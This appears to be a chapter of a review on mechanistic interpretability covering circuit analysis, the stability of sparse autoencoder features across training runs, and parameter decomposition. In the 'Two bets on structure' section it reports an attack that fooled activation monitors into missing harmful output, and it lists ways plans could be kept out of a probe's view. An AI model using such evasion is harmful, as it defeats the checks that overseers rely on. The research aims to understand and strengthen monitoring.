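Even the modest requirements can fail. Sharkey and colleagues report that a circuit may approximate a network's average behaviour on a task well but its behaviour on individual examples poorly, which suggests that the same parts don't produce all of the behaviour every time. They also warn that researchers have deliberately studied tasks that are easy to define and analyse. Herbert Simon had a similar worry about hierarchies, that the systems we have managed to understand may not be typical.

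### From one behaviour to unseen inputs

Suppose a company trains a probe to flag deceptive answers. If later conversations resemble those used to test the probe, its test accuracy shows how often it will be right, whatever the reason it works. Sharkey and colleagues note that such a monitor can be useful even if it can't distinguish a feature that recognises deception from a mechanism that causes it. It will flag both, and people can investigate further. An account of one behaviour must also identify parts and their roles, but only for inputs that produce the behaviour.

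Claims about safety often have to cover inputs that nobody has tried. Ordinary testing can support some of these claims without any assumptions about components. If 10,000 randomly chosen requests produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A system that handles a million requests a day could still fail up to 300 times a day. This bound applies only to requests like those in the test, and an attacker will look for different ones.

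Sharkey and colleagues discuss the hope that interpretability could support a stronger claim, that a model contains no mechanism that would make it deliberately behave badly. A weaker version would be to list all of a network's components and check that none concerns, say, biological weapons. Even this requires dividing up the whole network, including parts that were inactive in every test.

An incomplete list of components can be misleading. According to Sharkey and colleagues, sparse autoencoders trained on ordinary text generally lack a good direction for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations have one. Someone who used only ordinary text might have concluded that the model had no component for refusal, and missing a dangerous component in the same way would be much more serious.

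We would also need to know that the parts keep their roles on new inputs and don't combine in unexpected ways. Bushnaq and colleagues make part of this precise. Suppose components A and B explain the output on one input, and component C explains the output on another. We can merge the two explanations only if A, B and C together still give approximately the right output on both inputs. If adding C disrupts the output on the first input, each explanation may be correct separately, but we can't combine them to explain the network. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much of this robustness is necessary, or whether their own decomposition has enough of it.

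Finally, developers often train a model further after someone has analysed it. Sharkey and colleagues are fairly optimistic that its components will persist, because several studies suggest that *fine-tuning*, further training on more specialised data, mainly makes shallow changes to existing circuits. But this also suggests that training a model to refuse harmful requests leaves the underlying abilities in place, so someone could easily restore them.

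### Two bets on structure

Some AI safety researchers argue that mechanistic interpretability relies on two assumptions that it shouldn't. The first is that as AI systems become more capable, their structure will stay fixed enough for present methods to remain relevant. The second is that this structure predicts behaviour reliably enough to support claims about safety.

Two experiments are their main evidence against the bet on prediction. In 2024, Bailey and colleagues attacked monitors, including probes and sparse autoencoders, that check a language model's activations for signs of harmful output. They searched for additions to the prompt that would draw out harmful output while making the activations look harmless. The attacks drew out harmful output more than 90% of the time, and the monitors caught almost none of it. When the researchers retrained a monitor on all the previous attacks,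 they found a new attack that evaded it, and they repeated this more than 70 times. A probe can therefore be like Woodward's barometer. Its reading may track harmful output on ordinary prompts, but an attacker can change the reading without changing the output.

In the other experiment, McGrath and colleagues (2023) ablated, or removed, layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B to study how it recalls facts. Some layers contributed a lot directly to the correct answer, but removing them changed the result much less, because later layers typically made up for about 70% of the loss. For example, if a layer adds 10 points to the right answer's score, removing it may lower the final score by only 3. An ablation can therefore make an important part look unimportant.

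The critics doubt that structure will stay fixed and describe several ways it might change. Developers may give a model tools and an external memory, so that its plans are stored in a text file, where a probe of its activations can't detect them. A new architecture may make existing methods obsolete, and AI systems may design later architectures without regard to whether people can analyse them, as happened with Thompson's circuit. A harmful task may also be divided among several models, each doing only a share that looks harmless.

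The two experiments undermine the use of a single probe as a defence against attackers and of a single ablation as a measure of importance, but they don't show that networks lack components. Bailey and colleagues searched specifically for inputs that would defeat the monitors. In ordinary use, nothing comparable pushes a network's activations to evade a monitor, though developers could create such pressure by training a model to produce good readings. Backup layers also don't show that the removed layer had no role. When a surgeon removes one kidney, the other takes over much of its work, but the first kidney was working too.

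The critics also need to compare structure with the alternatives, because it may be an unreliable guide to behaviour on unseen inputs and still improve on past behaviour alone. Every claim about unseen inputs extrapolates from something, and behavioural tests extrapolate from past outputs. Sharkey and colleagues think it is difficult, and arguably impossible, to accurately predict a model's behaviour in new situations without understanding its internals.

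The assumption of fixed structure matters less if researchers can repeat the analysis. An auditor who examines each new model needs methods that work on that model, even if its components are new. So far, researchers have often been able to adapt their methods, though it has taken effort. Sharkey and colleagues cite cases in which methods built for transformers also worked on state space models, a rival design. Bushnaq and colleagues say that parameter decomposition applies readily to any architecture, although the language model they decomposed has only 67 million weights.

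Simon and colleagues review evidence that networks with different starting weights, architectures and even types of data learn similar representations, and that the similarity increases with size and performance. If this continues, more capable systems may be less alien than the critics expect. But Simon and colleagues caution that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. Similar representations can also have different parts. In the ship example, the two runs described the same plane, but neither direction from one run matched a direction from the other.

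The critics have a stronger case about agents, because no description of the network alone can be closed. Researchers can include an agent's notes and tools in the analysis, and text files may be easier to read than activations, but the system they must then analyse is larger and keeps changing.

### How philosophers would choose the parts

Much of this discussion assumes that a network has a correct set of parts and that the only problem is finding it. Williams and colleagues think many researchers hold this assumption without examining it. They cite *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, which describes the goal of much of the field as finding "the true, disentangled features".

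The assumption affects how researchers interpret their results. When they enlarge the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, separate directions for Siamese, Persian and Maine Coon cats may replace a single direction for cats. Researchers call this *feature splitting* and often regard it as a defect, because they have no principled way to decide which dictionary is right. Williams and colleagues reply that it is a defect only if there is a single right answer. In biology, mechanisms contain other mechanisms. The firing of a nerve cell is one activity in an account of a brain circuit, but it also results from many ion channels opening and closing, so a mechanistic account can be given at either level.

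Their point that different divisions may suit different goals is a form of *explanatory pluralism*. It implies that we should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. For example, someone who wants to stop a model from discussing pets may need only the direction for cats, while someone investigating why it confuses two breeds needs the finer directions.

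This is a good answer to feature splitting, but it doesn't justify every disagreement between analyses. Two runs that differ only in their random starting points serve the same purpose. A pluralist can accept both results if they are equally useful, as the two pairs of directions for the ship's heading are, but then neither result can count as the units that the network itself uses.

Williams and colleagues also recommend using behaviour to decide which parts to look for, instead of treating behavioural and mechanistic studies as rivals. Careful experiments can map where a model fails and test for signs of a particular algorithm. For example, if a network that adds long numbers makes most of its mistakes when it has to carry a 1 through several digits, we have reason to look for a part that carries. If its mistakes are unrelated to carrying, it may be using another procedure.

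Bushnaq and colleagues reach a similar standard from an engineering perspective, even though they hope to find a network's "ground truth" mechanisms. To decide how robust a decomposition must be, they suggest considering which ablations researchers will realistically perform and which inputs they care about. This is reasonable for editing a model or explaining one of its behaviours, but harder to apply to a safety claim, because nobody can list in advance the inputs an attacker will choose.

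## Whether features are stable units

It is easy to test whether a method finds the same parts of a network twice, even though people can disagree about whether the network has one correct set of parts. Researchers have run this test many times on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because it only requires retraining the SAE with a different random seed.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns its features

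Suppose x is the list of a layer's activations for one token. An SAE processes it in two steps:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder first computes f, a list with one number for each entry in the dictionary. The function σ replaces negative numbers with zero, so each number measures how strongly an entry is present. The decoder then rebuilds the activations by multiplying each column of W_dec, which is a direction, by its strength and adding up the results. Researchers call a dictionary entry a latent or, more loosely, a feature.

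Training adjusts the four sets of weights to reduce the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, for example by adding up all the strengths, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. A popular variant, the TopK SAE, has no such penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths for each token. For the 768 activations of the small language model GPT-2, an SAE might have 16,384 features and keep 64 of them.

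The loss rewards a short and accurate description of the activations. It has no term for what the features mean or how later layers use them, and different dictionaries can reach almost the same loss.

### Two runs on the same data

The features in a dictionary have no fixed order, so researchers must pair those from one run with those from another. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

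Two random directions would almost never match this closely, because in 768 dimensions their cosine is typically about 0.04 in absolute value. But two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are still about 46 degrees apart, so "matching" directions can differ considerably.

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same text in the same order and changing only the starting weights. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features on the larger model Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

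Many of the unshared features looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activity well, with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses.

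Overlap depends on the setup. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 91.8% of features matched across seeds in a dictionary of 512, 87.0% in one of 4,096 and 54.5% in one of 32,768, although the largest also had twice as many active features per input. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on a language model and argue that researchers should measure consistency routinely. Their figure is an average similarity, so we can't compare it directly with a share of matching features. If 60% of pairs had a cosine of 1 and the rest had 0.5, the average would be 0.80, but only 60% would match.

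Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less stable than SAEs trained with a penalty on total strength, but Song and colleagues found them more stable in the settings they chose. One suggested explanation is that the SAEs had different numbers of dead features, which never become active.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

Researchers choose the size of the dictionary, and the features also depend on that size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members can't be divided further). They tested completeness and atomicity on GPT-2, using eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features.

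One test of completeness adds single features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already represented that information and the sum counts it twice. The test found features of both kinds. Of the 1,536 features in the larger dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smaller one. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had cosine similarities of only about 0.3.

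Many of the other features came from feature splitting, as with the cat breeds discussed earlier. Another study found that a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded text. In these cases, the choice of dictionary seems to set how finely features divide the same content. But Leask and colleagues also found features in larger dictionaries that resembled several features in a smaller one, which suggests that they were combinations of those features.

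The dictionary's loss function can produce such combinations. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes along six perpendicular directions. A dictionary of six features needs two of them to represent a blue square, each with strength 1, for a total of 2. A dictionary of nine could use a single blue-square feature with strength √2, or about 1.41. A penalty on total strength therefore favours the combined feature, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

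To find out whether real features are combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 entries and used about four for each direction. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

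The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the features may contain more than these parts. The parts also come from another SAE, so they may not be the network's own units. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, but their results suggest that making the dictionary larger is unlikely to settle the question. Some features do reappear in dictionaries of different sizes. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, about 73% of the features in the dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary.

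### Different directions in the same subspace

When a feature fails to reappear, the new dictionary may have missed something, or it may describe the same thing with different directions. Consider two dictionaries for a space with four dimensions. One consists of the coordinate axes:

- e₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0)
- e₂ = (0, 1, 0, 0)
- e₃ = (0, 0, 1, 0)
- e₄ = (0, 0, 0, 1)

The other consists of these four vectors, which are also perpendicular to one another and have length 1:

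- h₁ = (½, ½, ½, ½)
- h₂ = (½, ½, −½, −½)
- h₃ = (½, −½, ½, −½)
- h₄ = (½, −½, −½, ½)

The cosine between any e and any h is ½ or −½, so no feature matches at 0.7. Yet each dictionary can reproduce everything the other can. For example, e₁ is half the sum of the four h vectors. (The two directions from the ship example earlier would just have passed at this threshold, because their cosines were about 0.707. Four dimensions leave more room for disagreement.)

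Sparsity sometimes determines which dictionary is better. The activation (1, 0, 0, 0) needs one feature from the first dictionary and four from the second. But (1, 1, 0, 0) is both e₁ + e₂ and h₁ + h₂, so it needs two features from either dictionary. The same is true of (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1). If the data contained only these last three patterns, a TopK SAE that kept two features per input could reconstruct them equally well with either dictionary.

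We can detect this situation by comparing subspaces instead of features. The squares of the cosines between e₁ and the four h vectors add up to 4 × 0.25 = 1, so e₁ lies in the space they span. For a random direction in 1,000 dimensions, the sum would average 0.004.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked for this pattern in GPT-2. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer, each with 16,384 features and 64 active at a time, changing only the starting weights. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the others, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

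This is much better than 30%, but the experiments differ in the model, the dictionary size and the kind of activations. Gerasimov and colleagues also compared only the decoder directions. Longer training doesn't seem to remove the instability, because the unstable share levelled off at about 8% even after ten billion tokens.

The stable features also contribute more to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions. They were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for the unstable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still did far more damage to both. Descriptions of unstable features often mentioned fragments of words, while those of stable features more often mentioned phrases. Given only a description, GPT-5 correctly classified the feature as stable or unstable 88% of the time.

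The directions of the unstable features were concentrated in a subspace with an effective dimension of 59–65% of the full 768, compared with about 80% for the stable features. The subspace's main directions from one run accounted for another run's unstable features almost as well as that run's own main directions did. Gerasimov and colleagues then built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 almost every time. Each feature in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, although the SAEs partly recovered the plane.

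This makes a change of directions a plausible explanation for much of the instability, but, as Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't prove that every unstable feature arises this way. The subspace is also large, with an effective dimension of about 450–500, or 59–65% of the 768 dimensions. Even a random subspace of that size would contain around 60% of any direction's squared length on average, so finding the subspace again is much less informative than finding the same plane again.

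### Plausible descriptions and shared starting points

Researchers often judge features by whether someone can describe them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this standard in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They then had a language model describe a sample of features, and measured how well each description predicted where the feature was active.

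In many cases, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. The scores fell almost to chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random code. This suggests that much of the structure comes from the text. A given word is rare and always enters the network as the same list of numbers, so an SAE can find a feature for that word even after random weights have scrambled the list.

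Heap and colleagues found that features in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of words, which suggests that they were more abstract, while features in the random networks stayed tied to one or a few words. Their result shows that a good description of a feature isn't enough evidence that the network learned it, but it doesn't show that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

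Checking whether features recur across training runs reveals problems that their descriptions don't. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, even though many features still had good descriptions. But this check can mislead if the runs don't start independently.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained TopK SAEs on DINOv2, a network that processes images, and found an average cosine of about 0.5 between matched features. They took this to mean, roughly, that half the concepts survived and half were new, although the four-dimensional example gives the same average with no feature surviving. To make dictionaries more stable, they proposed in *Archetypal SAE* that every dictionary direction be a weighted average of real data points, with positive weights. A relaxed version allows small deviations. Fel and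 colleagues reported that the method improved stability considerably with little or no loss of accuracy.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, traced the improvement to the starting point. The published method begins by grouping the data into clusters and uses the cluster centres as the first dictionary. Every run uses the same centres, so the dictionaries are identical before training starts. Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary SAE the same start and measured the average distance between matched features, where 0 means identical:

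| Type of SAE | Images (DINOv2) | Text (Pythia 160M) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

With a shared start, the ordinary SAE was more stable than the archetypal one. When archetypal SAEs were given different random starts on the text model, the distance between two runs was still about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, while for ordinary SAEs it had fallen to 0.17. The archetypal constraint seems to slow agreement between runs. These tests covered only one class of images (rabbits) and one layer of one language model, so the constraint may still help elsewhere, but the original comparison didn't show that it does.

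The same problem can affect other comparisons. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used one random seed for all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, its public collection. They think this probably helped another team match features between neighbouring layers.

### Predicting which features will recur

Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so it would help to recognise stable features from a single run. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six measurements, such as how often a feature is active and how much it improves the reconstruction. On Pythia 70M, the classifier ranked a randomly chosen stable feature above a randomly chosen unstable one 87% of the time. Ranking by frequency alone was right 61% of the time.

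The best single measurement was crowding, the average cosine between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowding alone reached 82%. Crowded features were more likely to recur. This surprised Lim and colleagues, who had expected a crowded region to leave more freedom to choose different directions, as in the four-dimensional example.

The matches might only reflect crowding, since it is easy in a crowded region to find some direction within 46 degrees, even if it belongs to a different feature. Lim and colleagues tested this by comparing when the features were active. Matched features were active on largely the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the next-best candidates had correlations of 0.03 or less, so the matches seem genuine. This doesn't contradict the subspace explanation, which concerns the features that fail to match.

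Features that match across training runs may still have different effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether removing a feature changes the network's output in the same way as removing its match from another run. In DINOv2, the share of pairs that pass this test rises from layer 6 to layer 11. The paper suggests reporting this share alongside the number of pairs with high cosine similarity. For editing a network, a feature with a similar direction is useful only if changing it has a similar effect.

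Comparisons also need enough seeds. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) matches features by their activity instead of their directions. In its small experiment with five SAEs, the choice of seeds added about twice as much uncertainty to the estimate as the choice of documents. A study with two or three seeds may therefore be less precise than its large sample of text suggests.

### After further training and in other networks

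The earlier evidence that fine-tuning makes mostly shallow changes gives some reason to expect a model's features to survive it. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) also describes SAEs as particularly effective for tracking how features shift between stages of training. But neither shows what share of features survives.

That share is hard to measure because the SAE adds instability of its own. Suppose 70% of features match between an SAE trained before fine-tuning and one trained afterwards. If two SAEs trained on the unchanged model match on only 75% of features, fine-tuning may have had little effect. Starting the second SAE from the first would reduce this noise, but then some features might match only because of the shared start, as in the archetypal comparison. We could also apply the old dictionary to the new model, which would show whether the old directions are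 still active in the same contexts but couldn't find new features.

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) shows how much this baseline matters. It studies pruning (removing some of a network's weights) rather than fine-tuning. SAEs trained with different seeds on the same model shared fewer than 4% of their features, counting only pairs that were each other's nearest neighbours. In the language model Gemma 3, this share was 2.7% before pruning and 2.1% after 60% of the weights were removed. Because agreement was so low even before pruning, these figures are hardly any evidence about whether particular features survived. The strict matching rule may not be the only reason for the low figures, since Gerasimov and colleagues got almost the same matches when they required one-to-one pairs.

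Across networks, too, the evidence is stronger for broad structure than for individual features. Lim and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that the spaces formed by SAE features recur across language models, especially in the middle layers. They also cite a 2026 study in which much of the apparent similarity between networks disappeared after a correction, although the same inputs still tended to be close neighbours in different networks. Their own classifier for feature stability, trained on Pythia 70M, scored 82% on Pythia 410M and 77% on GPT-2 after they rescaled its measurements. This suggests that similar properties make features stable in different models, but it is not evidence that the models contain the same features.

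*PhysSAE* (2026) found a similar pattern in networks that solve physics equations. Features from different SAE runs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35, but their causal effects were just as localised, by one measure, when the networks were retrained.

### If the reproducible unit is a subspace

A subspace is harder to describe than a feature because we have to describe how activity varies within it. We can't name it by reading the texts that activate one direction, since another run would give us a different direction and different texts. For example, earlier work found a group of GPT-2 features that together trace out a circle for the days of the week. The circle would be the same whether someone placed seven features around it or five, so we may learn more from its shape than from any of the directions.

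The effect of an intervention also depends on which dictionary we happened to train. If the activation is (1, 1, 0, 0), removing e₁ leaves (0, 1, 0, 0), but removing h₁ leaves (½, ½, −½, −½). Removing the whole subspace has the same effect with either dictionary, but it also removes anything else represented there. That may be acceptable for a plane that contains only days of the week. A subspace with an effective dimension of 450 could hold information about many unrelated things, so removing all of it would be imprecise.

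Knowing that a subspace is reproducible is useful only if the subspace is small. The full 768-dimensional space is perfectly reproducible, since every run starts with the same activations, but we learn nothing about the network's parts from this. A small subspace that recurs across runs is a more promising candidate for a component, although researchers would still have to show that the network reuses it.

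About half the features in the GPT-2 experiment recurred in nearly every run, so researchers can reasonably study those features one at a time. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several runs and used the ones that recurred most often to build new dictionaries, which they trained briefly. The new dictionaries were more stable than ordinary ones and reconstructed the activations about as well.

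Keeping only the stable features would be risky for safety work. Unstable features have little effect on average, but the tests used ordinary text, where a feature for something rare and dangerous would seldom be active. A company that wants to monitor one known danger can train a probe on labelled examples instead of relying on an SAE's choice of directions. But a probe detects only what someone has thought to label, and part of the appeal of SAEs is that they might reveal dangers nobody has thought of.

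## Whether circuits and parameter components are reused

A feature that appears in every analysis may still matter for only one narrow task. To find out whether a network reuses its parts, researchers identify which parts each of two tasks depends on and compare them.

### One circuit in two tasks

Much of the early evidence comes from GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. They are tiny by current standards. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In the first, the model must complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the beach, and Ben gave a towel to" with the name that has appeared only once. In the second, it reads that a table holds, say, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and must give the colour of one of them.

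They used path patching to find the attention heads behind each answer. They replaced a head's activations with those from a similar prompt that has a different answer, and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer fell. After finding the heads that affect the output directly, they looked for the heads that influence those, and continued backwards through the model in the same way.

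GPT-2 Medium completes the sentence about Anna and Ben in three steps. Some heads detect that "Ben" occurs twice. *Inhibition heads* then pass on a signal to ignore the repeated name, and *mover heads* copy the name they still attend to, "Anna". The first and last steps are the same in the colour task and use mostly the same heads. In the middle step, a different group of heads passes on which object the question is about, so the mover heads receive a signal about where to look instead of what to ignore.

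Merullo and colleagues kept the 2% of heads that mattered most at each stage. This left 32 heads in the two circuits combined, and 25 of them (78%) belonged to both. Four belonged only to the name circuit and three only to the colour circuit. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so two random sets of this size would share about two. The 78% depends on the 2% cut-off, and Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no exact way to measure overlap. In the smallest GPT-2, by contrast, the name circuit shares essentially no heads with a circuit that completes phrases such as "from 1732 to 17" with a later year.

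The model always names one of the three colours, but it answers only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. The inhibition heads are active here too, but they spread their signal over all the colours, and replacing their activations slightly improves the model's preference for the right answer. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make the circuit behave more as it does in the name task, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The mover heads therefore seem to respond similarly to inhibition in both tasks, which is better evidence of reuse than a count of shared heads. But the same inhibition heads help with one task and slightly hinder the other, so we can't infer a head's contribution to a new task from its contribution to a familiar one alone.

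### The same steps in different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through training. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, whose developers saved 154 copies of each model during training on 300 billion tokens. For four simple tasks, including the name task, they searched the copies for the smallest circuit that reached at least 80% of the model's performance. A circuit can therefore leave up to a fifth of the performance unexplained, and the researchers note that nobody has a definitive way to check that a circuit includes every relevant part.

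Tigges and colleagues found that the algorithm for the name task stayed the same during training while the heads that carried it out changed. The heads for each step appeared at similar times in models of different sizes. Induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text, emerged in most models soon after 2 billion training tokens, and mover heads emerged between 2 and 8 billion. Later, individual heads sometimes lost their role, but the model performed just as well. The algorithm was also similar in models of very different sizes, although larger models used more parts.

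These results support the claim that the algorithm is persistent and universal, but not that the heads are. Someone who had mapped the circuit early in training would still know later how the model chooses the name, but if they used that map to pick a head to remove, they might pick the wrong one. The evidence covers only easy tasks and ordinary training, not fine-tuning.

A newer approach traces features instead of heads, using *transcoders*, networks that imitate a block of neurons with a larger set of units, only a few of which are active for each token. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used transcoders to trace how features in Claude 3.5 Haiku influence one another. When the model added 36 and 59, one active feature was specific to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. The same feature was active when the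 model worked out the year of a journal article from its volume number, although the text contained no sum. The model thus reused the feature on inputs that have little in common on the surface. But the researchers estimate that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Why removing one part at a time can mislead

In the Chinchilla 7B experiment described earlier, later layers made up for most of the effect of removing a layer. McGrath and colleagues called this self-repair the Hydra effect. It can happen because removing a part changes the inputs to later parts, which may then do things they don't normally do. The change in the output therefore combines the loss of the removed part's own contribution with the reactions of the later parts.

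In the extreme case, two parts each compute the right answer, and a later part passes it on if at least one of them has supplied it. Someone who removes them one at a time would conclude that neither matters, because the answer is lost only when both are removed. Testing parts one at a time can also make unnecessary parts look important. If one part adds 5 points to a score and another subtracts 5, removing one of them changes the score, although the network would do just as well without the pair.

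Removing parts separately and together can reveal such cases. In a small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, the probability of correctly closing an angle bracket is 0.547. It falls to 0.158 without one component, to 0.243 without another and to 0.046 without both. The first removal divides the odds by 6.4, the second by 3.8 and the joint removal by 25. The joint effect is close to the product of the separate effects (6.4 × 3.8 ≈ 24), so neither component seems to be a backup for the other. But researchers can't test every combination, because 10,000 components form about 50 million pairs and a backup may involve more than two parts.

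### Dividing the weights

Parameter decomposition addresses this problem by searching for the combinations that do the most damage. Bushnaq and colleagues call their version VPD. It applies to a network's weight matrices, the tables of numbers that turn one list of activations into the next. They write each matrix W as a sum:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term UVᵀ is a *subcomponent*, which reads the activations along one direction, V, and writes the result along another, U. For example, if V is (1, 0) and U is (2, 1), the input (3, 7) has a dot product of 3 with V, so the output is 3 times U, or (6, 3). Δ contains the remainder, so the parts add up exactly to the original weights. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Researchers can group subcomponents that work together into larger parameter components, but Bushnaq and colleagues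 could usually interpret subcomponents individually and rarely grouped them.

A second network learns to estimate how important each subcomponent is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a subcomponent has importance g, training may multiply it by any number from g to 1, so only a subcomponent with importance 0 can be removed entirely. The output should stay close to that of the original network whatever the multipliers are. Training tries random multipliers and also adjusts them step by step to find those that disturb the output most.

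Other penalties keep the explanation short. One penalizes total importance, so that each token needs few subcomponents. Another penalizes subcomponents that are important for many tokens, which discourages combining unrelated mechanisms. A third keeps Δ small.

The output must stay correct whichever combination of unimportant components we remove. This rules out splitting one general computation into parts that falsely appear specialised. Suppose a weight doubles its input, whatever the text is about. We could split the weight into 2 + 2 − 2 and claim that the first part handles text about cats, the second handles text about dogs, and the third is never important. On text about cats, removing the second and third parts together leaves 2, so the output is correct with only one part in use. But removing only the third leaves 4, which makes the output twice as large as it should be. The same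 requirement excludes the lookup table described earlier, which has a separate component for every example.

### Results on a small model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, only 9,972 ended up in use. On average, 205 of these (about 2%) are important for a given token, so the average subcomponent is important for about one token in 50, though a few that are almost always active raise this figure.

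The next table shows how well different selections of subcomponents predict text. The last column shows how much of its training the original model had completed when it had the same loss as each selection.

| What runs | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important subcomponents and random fractions of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
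| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A loss of 2.94 instead of 2.71 means that the correct token typically gets about 21% less probability. The original model had already reached a loss this low after 12% of its training, so what the important subcomponents leave out is comparable to what the model gained from the other 88%.

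*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the decomposition only partly meets the requirement about combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage by KL divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of probabilities and grows as they diverge. After 20 steps of searching for harmful multipliers, the divergence from the original output was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40. Guessing evenly among all 50,277 tokens would give at most 10.8, so removing the wrong combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents is much worse than replacing the model with random guesses. Bushnaq and colleagues think they can improve on this, but they don't aim for complete robustness. In theory, an adversary could exploit random interference from unused parts to rule out a sensible decomposition.

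Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders. For the same number of active parts, transcoders trained in the usual way increased the loss more than VPD did. This advantage disappeared when they trained the transcoders to match the model's final output, as VPD does. Under their training conditions, the best of these transcoders raised the loss by about 0.2, compared with about 0.4 for VPD. But transcoders that had always received activations from the intact model raised the loss by about 3 when their inputs contained one another's errors, while VPD's figure hardly changed. This supports the claim that VPD picks out fragments of the model's own computation, whereas a transcoder can learn a substitute that works only under the conditions it was trained in.

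VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues made eight times as many subcomponents available, the number in use stayed about the same, unlike with transcoders. Their second test is less convincing. It measured the share of units in a small decomposition that had more than one close match in a larger one, which was 57% for one type of transcoder and 2.7% for VPD. But subcomponents from different VPD runs generally have few close matches, which would lower this share even if VPD did split features.

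### Jobs that span several heads

The attention results are the most relevant to reuse. One head in the model's second layer puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so researchers would normally call it a previous-token head. But many other heads also attend to the previous token. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to a pair of subcomponents, one in the query matrix and one in the key matrix, which together determine how much each position attends to others. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, and removing the interaction between the two did so in every head that had attended strongly to those tokens.

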